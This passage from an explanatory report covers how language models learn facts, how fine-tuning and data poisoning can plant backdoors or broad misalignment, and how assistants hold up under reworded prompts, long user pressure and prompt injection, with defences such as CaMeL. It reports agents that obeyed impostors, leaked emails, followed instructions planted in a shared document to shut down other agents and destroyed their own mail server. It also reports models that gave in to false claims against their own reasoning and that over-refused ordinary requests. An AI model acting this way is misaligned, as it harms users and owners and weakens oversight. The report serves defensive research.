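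The formula failed here because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again, while each theorem that passes stays proved. LeCun could fairly reply that a model searching for text that satisfies a strict external test already partly follows his own design. But he had argued that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", and the model inside this system still predicts tokens.

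His own position has moved in this direction. The 2024 slides list mathematics among the things language models are not good for. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

The more useful distinction seems to be between outputs that a program can check and outputs that it can't. The case against next-word predictors is weak for the clinic's bookings, word limits and any dose that a program can look up in a table. It is stronger for a reply that gets every fact right but omits a warning that a particular patient needed, because no program can reliably detect the omission. LeCun's design would have trouble with that reply too, since its guardrail would have to detect the same omission.

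## Whether learning from less data helps or harms

If no program can detect a missing warning, the clinic might try to teach the model which warnings its patients need, using its own guidelines and a few hundred answers that its nurses have approved. Specialised fields often have little more text than that, which is the problem Du worked on. But if a model can learn from so few examples, a few hundred bad ones may also be enough to harm it.

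### How often a model must see a fact

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) measured how recall of a fact depends on how often it appears in the training text. They trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million weights, on English Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test. For each fact in the test, they counted the training sentences that mention both of its parts, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models answered 26% to 33% of questions correctly when the count was below 1,024, and 79% to 89% when it was higher.

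They also fitted a curve to the results:

chance of a wrong answer = 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of mentions, and a higher α means the model learns more from each one. The best model had an α of 0.12, so ten times as many mentions reduced its errors by only about a quarter. On this curve, the model has a 34% chance of answering correctly after 10 mentions and a 49% chance after 100. A dosing rule that only one clinic uses might never be mentioned that often.

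Today's assistants should need fewer mentions, because the research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) consistently finds that larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. The count of mentions is also rough, because a sentence can mention an aircraft and its manufacturer without saying who built it.

### Why rewording matters more than repetition

Repeating a fact in the same words may never be enough for a model to learn to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and then asked about the other half. The table shows how accuracy depended on the text about each person.

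| Text about each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

The model trained on only one version of each biography could recite the biographies almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about them. A larger model still failed after training on each biography 1,350 times.

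To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's activations. With one fixed biography, it could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, so a question that contained only the person's name gave it too little to work from. With five reworded and reordered versions, the classifier was almost always right as soon as it reached the name. (Five versions doesn't mean five exposures, since training passed over the data hundreds of times.)

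Two other results are encouraging for anyone with little text. Rewording some people's biographies also improved recall of people whose biographies stayed the same. When the researchers mixed the practice questions into the first stage of training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other people, with only one biography of each to learn from.

A clinic can have a language model do the rewording. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) expanded a small set of documents into 455 million tokens of new text and trained Llama 3 8B on it. The method lists the people, places and other things in each document and has a model write about how they relate. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the documents without having them in the prompt, the training raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage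 points, while plain paraphrasing improved accuracy much more slowly.

According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same method, this was 80% of the gain from having the source documents available when answering. The clinic would therefore pay to generate and train on hundreds of millions of tokens and still do slightly worse than if it had looked up the right page.

### Teaching one fact after another

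Guidelines also change, so the clinic would have to keep teaching the model new facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught 20 facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another, using either the same statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

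When asked afterwards about the first 19 facts, the model that had learned from repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, and the one that had learned from varied examples answered 46%.

A further experiment suggests that varied examples help the model keep facts it already knows, rather than storing new facts more firmly. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the method separately for each stage. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. A clinic could therefore teach its model one guideline well and still lose it months later by using repeated statements in an update.

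The forgotten facts were not entirely gone. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69% of the increase in the original statement's log probability from training. This remaining increase does little to help a patient who asks a question and gets the wrong answer.

### Why rare facts invite hallucination

Kalai and colleagues' theorem sets a minimum on a pretrained model's errors, based on the share of facts that appear once in its training data, but it doesn't describe how a model comes to give confident answers about people it has never read about. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in small models trained on invented biographies.

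At first, the models learned only how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people in the data. When they began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the data, but still far more confident than they should have been.

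The models seem to have learned a general way of getting from a name to an answer, and to have used it even for names with no stored answer. If so, a model's knowledge of common drugs could make it more likely to invent a dose for a rare one.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

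### What a thousand examples can change

Changing a model's style takes much less data. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 high-quality examples to produce LIMA, a competitive assistant. They proposed that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches a style or format for talking to users.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, agree that most knowledge comes from pretraining but found that fine-tuning does more than set a style. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short questions and answers, selected by how reliably the model already knew them. Training on facts it always got right gave 40.5% accuracy on new questions, while training on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6%. The improvement was largest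 on new questions that the model also got right only some of the time, where accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. The choice of examples therefore affected how much of its knowledge the model could use.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compare small and large training sets more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and, separately, on Tülu 3, a much larger collection. The table also includes the assistant that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, made by applying its full post-training to the same pretrained model.

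| Test | 3,468 conversations | Tülu 3 | Alibaba's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 83.6% | 80.7% | 90.8% |
| Programming | 83.8% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| Instructions that a program can check | 57.5% | 71.7% | 86.0% |
| Share of claims in biographies that the evidence supports | 36.0% | 34.4% | 60.5% |

Training on the small set worked as well as training on the large one for mathematics, but scored 14 points lower on following instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not explain the whole gap. Still, a few thousand examples seem to be much better at teaching a model to sound like an assistant than at teaching it to follow instructions. Training on the larger set also did not make the biographies more accurate.

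### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Sample answers written by people often contain facts that the model never learned. Gekhman and colleagues tested how training on such facts affects a model. They had PaLM 2-S answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown facts ranged from none to all.

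The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With half the facts unknown, accuracy on separate test questions peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. With every fact unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

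A simple formula fits these results well:

accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned in fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good. The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

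Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the questions about those facts but replacing the answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. Across all questions, about 36% of its replies were right and 22% were wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary model at its best. Unlike the ordinary model's accuracy, this result hardly changed with longer training.

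### Forgetting what it knew and guessing what it didn't

Gekhman and colleagues believe that the model learns to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. It repeated the experiment on three open models from the Qwen and Llama families. When the training set included unknown facts, the main model's accuracy on facts it had known reliably fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Without unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%.

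They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million facts about realistic names, but by at most 4 points after a million facts about random labels. If the model were learning a general tendency to guess, or running out of capacity, the two kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

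Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which each name has an internal representation k. Learning a new fact also changes the scores of possible answers about an old name:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × (answer term) × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The last part measures how much the two representations overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, while the random label has almost no such effect. This is consistent with an earlier finding in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that after a model learns new facts, the new answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

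Drug names look like a bad case, though none of these studies tested them. Related drugs often share an ending, such as "-statin" or "-pril", so a new drug's name may overlap with drug names the model has already learned.

Much of the damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty whenever the model's probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself, a method called self-distillation. This reduced the decline from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the same method reduced the decline from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the assistant's answers worse.

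Interference explains why a model loses facts it had, but it is less helpful for explaining why a model answers questions it never knew the answers to. The original idea still seems right for those cases. Becker and colleagues checked each claim in their training conversations by asking the pretrained model five questions about it, twice each. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

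They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same numbers of answers and refusals. The share of known claims among the factual ones was 100%, 50% or 0%. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, while the others declined 13 times and 4 times. The evidence supported 52% of its claims, compared with 39% to 40% for the other two. A half-and-half mixture was hardly better than using only unknown claims, so removing some of the unfamiliar material may achieve little. (The three sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, which could account for part of the effect.)

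Like other methods that teach caution, this one has a drawback. In the main version of the experiment, removing unknown claims from the training answers cut the unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also cut the supported ones from about 5,100 to 2,600. The model also refused 30 of 541 test prompts that asked it to follow simple instructions, mostly for creative writing. This is probably a worthwhile trade-off for a clinic that mainly wants safe answers about medicine, but refusing a legitimate request is still a failure of control.

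### How a little data can corrupt a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a few bad documents can compromise a model even when its training set is large. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and planted documents meant to create a backdoor. About 250 of these documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The same pattern held for poisoned examples in fine-tuning.

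If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about one millionth of the largest training set. But 250 is a lot of repetitions for a single association, more than many true facts get. Surprisingly, though, the clean text didn't dilute the association. One possible reason, suggested by Kaplan and colleagues' work, is that a trigger unlike anything else in the data would overlap little with other text. The clean text might then not overwrite it, and learning it might leave the model's ordinary performance intact, which would also make the backdoor hard to notice.

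Harmful behaviour can also spread well beyond the examples that taught it. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users. This looks like the reverse of what Anthropic achieved with its small set of chats about ethical dilemmas.

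In May 2026, Evans and colleagues reported that models learned to treat claims as true even though their training documents labelled those claims as false. A clinic that fine-tunes its assistant on a leaflet correcting common myths about vaccines might therefore accidentally teach it that the myths are true. Supplying facts in the prompt avoids this particular risk because it doesn't change the model's weights.

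### What it costs to check

Teaching a behaviour can take far less data than showing that the model has learned it. By Cheng and colleagues' formulas, the clinic needed 10,260 conversations to find out which levels of formality its assistant could reach. A program can hold these conversations and score the replies, so the test mainly takes computing time.

A reliability estimator needs examples with known right answers. Schmaltz (2025) used 5,000 prompts to fine-tune each language model in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following*, the revised version of his word-ordering study. To check the model's answers, he trained the estimator on 20,000 examples and calibrated it on another 20,000. Checking this one simple skill took eight times as many examples as teaching it. He didn't test whether fewer checking examples would have worked as well.

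His labels took almost no human time, because a program could compare each answer with the original sentence. The clinic would need nurses to judge whether an answer follows the guidelines. At one minute per answer, 40,000 answers would take about 670 hours, or roughly four months of one nurse's working time.

Neither kind of test is much use against a planted backdoor, because the attacker can type in a trigger that ordinary prompts rarely contain. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, the clinic would need about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. Its 10,260 conversations would have a chance of about 1%.

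### When data efficiency serves control

A model that learns quickly helps the clinic if the clinic chooses the examples itself and they draw on what the model already knows. A few hundred approved answers could teach the model to use a calmer tone or to mention when to see a doctor. Those answers should leave out facts the model can't recall, or give "I don't know" as the response to questions about them. New doses should go in the prompt, where one mention is usually enough.

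Developers may be able to make a model quick to learn behaviour but slow to absorb facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the self-attention layers, the model learned the question-and-answer task and kept 93% accuracy on its old facts, but picked up only 1% of the new ones. This method might stop a model from absorbing a false fact, such as a wrong dose, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from learning to deceive, since it is designed to let the model learn new behaviour.

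The clinic's riskiest choice would be to fine-tune its assistant on patient chats that nobody has read. These chats would be its cheapest source of data, and very realistic, but one person could start 250 of them.

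## Whether control survives changed wording, long conversations and hostile text

Bad chats that someone plants affect the assistant only after the clinic trains on them, but every patient's messages change its input immediately. Most patients introduce unusual wording by accident, through a spelling mistake or an odd phrase. A few argue for half an hour because they sincerely believe something false, and one or two may try to take control of the assistant. An assistant can handle the accidents well and the attacks badly, because an attacker, unlike a patient who makes a random mistake, keeps searching for wording that works.

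### Changed wording

Trivial changes to a prompt could make older models fail. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 study that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its best.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means stray spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and "added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

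| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding had little effect on the stronger models, but typing errors lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. GPT-5 might have scored higher with its normal amount of reasoning.

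The small losses from paraphrase probably understate how much performance would drop with a worried patient's untidy wording. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have tidied the questions into the kind of language that models handle best.

A single type of change also altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. If two assistants are a point or two apart on clean questions, the clinic can't tell from those scores which will do better with its patients.

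### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose the clinic asks two assistants ten questions, each in four equivalent wordings. Assistant A gets nine questions right in every wording and the tenth wrong in every wording. Assistant B gets six right in every wording and misses each of the other four once, each time in a different wording.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 40 | 36 | 36 |
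| Accuracy with the worst of the four wordings | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right in all four wordings | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two assistants have the same average, and there is no bad wording that the clinic could avoid with either one. But a patient who asks B one of those four questions may get a right or wrong answer depending on the phrasing, and testing each question once would usually miss this.

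Romanou and colleagues measure the difference by splitting the variance in correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong) into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The researchers' brittleness score is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. Both assistants have a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of A's variance is between questions, so its brittleness is zero. B has a success rate of 75% on four of the ten questions, which gives a within-question variance of 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a brittleness of 83%. Real models scored up to about 50%. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each prompt once and so counted some random variation as brittleness.

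*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes a simpler report that gives the usual score alongside the worst and best accuracy across all equivalent versions of a test, and records which kind of change caused each difference.

Leading models of late 2026 still behave somewhat like assistant B. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all four right in about 89% of families (0.97⁴), so the failures seem to be scattered over many families instead of confined to a few hard ones. Of the failures, 73% involved reading images, so a clinic that handles only text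 should see fewer.

### Unfamiliar subjects

Changing the subject of a question, unlike changing its wording, may require facts the model never learned well. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give a rough idea of how much this matters. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims.

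The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. This is stricter than the usual meaning of hallucination, because a true statement with the wrong source counts as one. For programming, the rate is the share of replies that contain an invented package, function or installation command.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
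|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues tested the open-weight models only without web search, and these models averaged between 75.8% and 80.1%. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 did better than the older GPT-5, with a lower average of 58.8% compared with 71.8%.

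Citing a real document is easier than reporting it correctly, which partly explains how these rates can fit with Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent a citation. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the source still didn't support 29.5% of its claims, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A patient who clicked on the link would usually find a real page, and might well assume that the assistant had read it properly.

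The differences between fields also reflect how the researchers built the questions. They drew the medical questions from particular guidelines, which these models had to recall or find. The clinic puts its own guidelines in the prompt, which should help a good deal.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models were more likely to abstain when asked about an artwork or research paper that didn't exist than about a real but little-known one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contain just enough about a real item for the model to attempt a guess. If so, the clinic should worry more about questions on rare drugs than about questions on imaginary ones.

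A model can also be wrong with high confidence on a subject it handles badly, and a confidence cut-off won't catch those errors. Lippmann (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling*, had software agents diagnose such blind spots and write training examples aimed at them. This reduced confident errors while maintaining overall accuracy and calibration. The method requires finding the blind spots first, whereas a system that rejects unfamiliar inputs, such as Schmaltz's, doesn't require anyone to predict those inputs.

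### Long conversations

In *HalluHard*, the hallucination rate rose in later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. The models were reading their own earlier mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell because conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to fixing one function. Whether a longer conversation leads to more hallucination therefore seems to depend on what it contains.

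A long conversation may fill up with a user's false beliefs. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sincerely mistaken and never gives in. This simulated user read each reply and wrote a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns. It started from a false fact in 100 conversations and from a stereotype in another 100. The tested model "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice, so partial concessions didn't count.

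| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

(The figures for false facts include between 2 and 8 questions per model that it got wrong before any pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, though a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts.)

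These are bad results for recent commercial models, and a five-turn test would have missed much of the problem. Few patients would object 24 times, but some anxious ones might object five or ten. Tang and colleagues found that an adaptive user caused far more collapses than objections written in advance did.

More knowledge wouldn't have prevented many of these failures. When the researchers could read a model's reasoning, they found the correct position there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. DeepSeek, for example, disagreed for 11 turns with a user who believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. On the twelfth, it called agreement a lie in its reasoning and planned to add a corrective note, but then agreed in its reply and left the note out.

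### Recovering from a false statement

The clinic will want to know whether a model that has accepted something false stays wrong. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied how context and wording affect which facts a model can produce. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in two different wordings. For the eight small models they ran themselves, these made up between 1.5% and 21% of 1,500 questions. They then contradicted the model up to four times with increasing force, saved the conversation at the point where it first adopted the false answer, and continued it in several ways.

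Two of the models, Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, adopted the false answer in 96% and 93% of cases. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model gave the right answer every time and Llama only 8% of the time. In a new conversation Llama was right 89% of the time, so it still stored the fact but had lost access to it in the earlier conversation.

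These comparisons changed the wording of the last question as well as the history, so Dutta and colleagues repeated part of the test with the wording fixed. Llama then answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the full history and 42 with a neutral one. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference.

The way the user applied pressure mattered too. One small Qwen model adopted the false answer 27 percentage points more often when the challenges came one at a time than when they came together at the end. Among six larger models run by outside providers, 79 of 87 answers were correct when the question came straight after the model had given in, but only 57 were correct when the question was reworded and asked after five neutral exchanges. That comparison changes both the wording and the delay. In a cleaner test on Llama, rewording made no clear difference.

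A model that fails to recover may abstain or hedge instead of repeating the falsehood, and in a clinic, hedging is a much better failure than giving a wrong dose. Of 126 answers given with the full history, 68 were correct, 20 endorsed the false claim and 36 abstained or hedged.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared ways of repairing such a conversation, using seven older open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The main measure is how much probability the model still gives to the user's wrong answer w:

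residue = P(w after the repair) − P(w in a clean conversation)

Asking the model to ignore the earlier claims often left a large residue, such as 0.63 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder set of questions. The table shows how many of the 14 combinations of model and question set met a strict standard for returning to normal.

| Repair | Returned to normal |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, or the model is told to ignore it or check itself | 2 to 3 of 14 |
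| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| The program deletes the history of pressure | 14 of 14 |

The last result is close to guaranteed, since a model with no history of pressure receives almost the same text as in the clean conversation. The failure of plain requests is more informative, because it means a patient who says "sorry, I was wrong about that" may not undo the effect of the mistaken claim.

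Adding trusted evidence without deleting anything also worked. It raised accuracy from 37% to 93% and cut the share of answers that followed the user's false claim from 41% to 4%. Shnaidman took the evidence from the benchmark itself, so these figures are a best case for retrieval. The clinic might still prefer adding evidence to deleting messages, because deletion could also remove the message in which the patient mentioned being pregnant.

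It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Dutta and colleagues found that starting a fresh conversation did not generally help the six hosted models, which mostly recovered without one.

### The tension between obedience and security

The assistant is meant to listen to a patient, even one who argues, but not to whoever wrote a letter that the patient pastes in. Controllability and robustness conflict here because developers train models to follow instructions given as text. If a model obeys whatever it reads, anyone who can get text in front of it can direct it, including people who write emails, web pages and shared documents. A model that ignored all instructions in its input would avoid this problem but would be useless to the clinic.

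Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. In one method, described in 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked text from web pages and other tools below instructions from the developer and the user. They then generated examples that trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones, such as a patient's request for an answer in Spanish, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. After this training, GPT-3.5 was much harder to misdirect, even with types of attack left out of the examples, but it also refused some harmless requests.

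Ranking is still only a learned tendency, and Queen and Zou's retest found that newer models remain somewhat susceptible to prompt injection.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and limits what a fooled model can do. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind, called CaMeL. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to read a referral letter and book the specialist it names. The work then goes in four steps:

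1. One model sees only the patient's request and writes a short program: read the letter, extract a name, book an appointment with that person.
2. A second model reads the letter. It has no access to the booking system and can only return a value, in this case a name.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy, such as "a name taken from a letter must match a doctor on our list".

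The letter can't add a step that emails the patient's records to a stranger, because the first model fixed the steps without seeing it. The letter can still supply the wrong name. If the patient only wants a summary, the letter can also make that summary false, since the guarantee covers what the system does and not whether what it writes is true.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of such assistants, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. Some tasks don't fit the design well because the right next step depends on what a document says. For example, a patient might reasonably want an assistant to follow whatever instructions are in a hospital's letter, but the design has to restrict such requests.

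### Fixed and adaptive tests

Researchers have often tested a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it. Like measuring average accuracy over wordings, this can miss the worst case. A real attacker looks for that case and can study the defence first. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

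Those 12 defences relied on careful prompts, extra training, filters or hidden checks. None separated reading from acting as CaMeL does, so the result provides little evidence about that approach. CaMeL's guarantee comes from the software around the model and doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

A model that rarely fails is still vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

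### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) let people freely probe working AI agents. In February 2026, they ran six agents on a chat server for two weeks, four using Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and they didn't need a person to approve each action. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to mislead them.

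The study documents ten vulnerabilities. Six of them concern who was in charge:

- Three agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners, and one of them handed over 124 email records.
- An agent refused to "share" emails containing bank and medical details but forwarded the same emails when asked to do that instead.
- An agent that had refused a researcher more than 12 times gave in to emotional pressure.
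- An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and gave up control of its files and administration.
- While someone posed as its owner, an agent sent a made-up emergency message to its whole contact list.
- An agent followed instructions that someone had added to an online document it had helped to write, and tried to shut down other agents.

The other four had less to do with obedience. One agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret. Two agents exchanged messages in a loop for about an hour. Stored files and large attachments piled up until an email server stopped working, and no agent warned its owner. One agent returned unexplained errors on politically sensitive topics because of restrictions set by the model's provider.

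Shapira et al. also count six cases as safety behaviours. One agent faced at least 14 kinds of prompt injection and rejected them all. Others refused to forge the sender of an email, to alter stored personal data, and to believe an impostor who claimed that their real owner's account had been taken over (although their check was circular). Two agents noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both, and agreed on a more cautious policy. In the sixth case, one agent taught another a new skill, which is good teamwork but only loosely related to safety.

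The study collected notable cases and didn't count all the attempts, so ten against six isn't a failure rate. It is more revealing that the same agent rejected the 14 kinds of injection but obeyed the altered document and the impostor. That agent would have had a perfect score on a fixed test made of those 14 kinds.

Shapira et al. conclude that the agents let authority be settled in conversation, so anyone confident or persistent enough could acquire it. Ranking instructions by source can't help when the model misidentifies the source. An ordinary login system could establish who the owner is before the model reads any text. Shapira et al. also argue that no increase in capability will stop an agent from trusting a document it fetched from an address that someone else controls. That seems too strong, since a better model might well be less likely to trust such a document, though that wouldn't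 be a guarantee. Under a design like CaMeL's, the altered document could still have misled the agent about its contents, but it couldn't have started a shutdown.

### Which methods hold under which change

The table compares the main methods by how well they hold up.

| Method | Changed wording or subject | Long conversations | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training, including ranked instructions | Helps, but typing errors still cost several points | Leading models still give way under long pressure | Fewer successful attacks, though adapted ones often work |
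| A grammar enforced on the output | Holds for format | Holds for format | Holds for format, but the values can be false |
| Trusted documents in the prompt | Help if the search finds the right passage | Restored most of the lost accuracy in small models | Help only while outsiders can't edit the documents |
| Rejecting unfamiliar cases | Keeps accuracy high but rejects most cases | Schmaltz's tests didn't cover this | Schmaltz's tests didn't cover this |
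| Deleting or summarising the history | No effect | Works in small models, and larger ones may not need it | Removes hostile text from the chat but not from stored files |
| Separating reading from acting | No effect | No effect | Stops the text from choosing actions |

Only the methods that ordinary software enforces hold against an attacker, and they cover only format and actions. To control the content of answers, the clinic has to rely on methods that work most of the time. These are reasonable for handling patients' typing errors but offer poor protection against someone who can try repeatedly. The clinic can reduce what an attacker stands to gain by giving the assistant no access to patient records and no ability to send messages.

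## Whether these are the right goals for current systems

The clinic can limit its assistant's access with ordinary software, but making the assistant's answers controllable and robust takes research. The people doing that research could instead study, for example, how to keep much more powerful systems from causing a catastrophe. So it matters whether ordinary progress would achieve the two goals anyway, and whether achieving them would make stronger systems safer.

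### The case for working on them now

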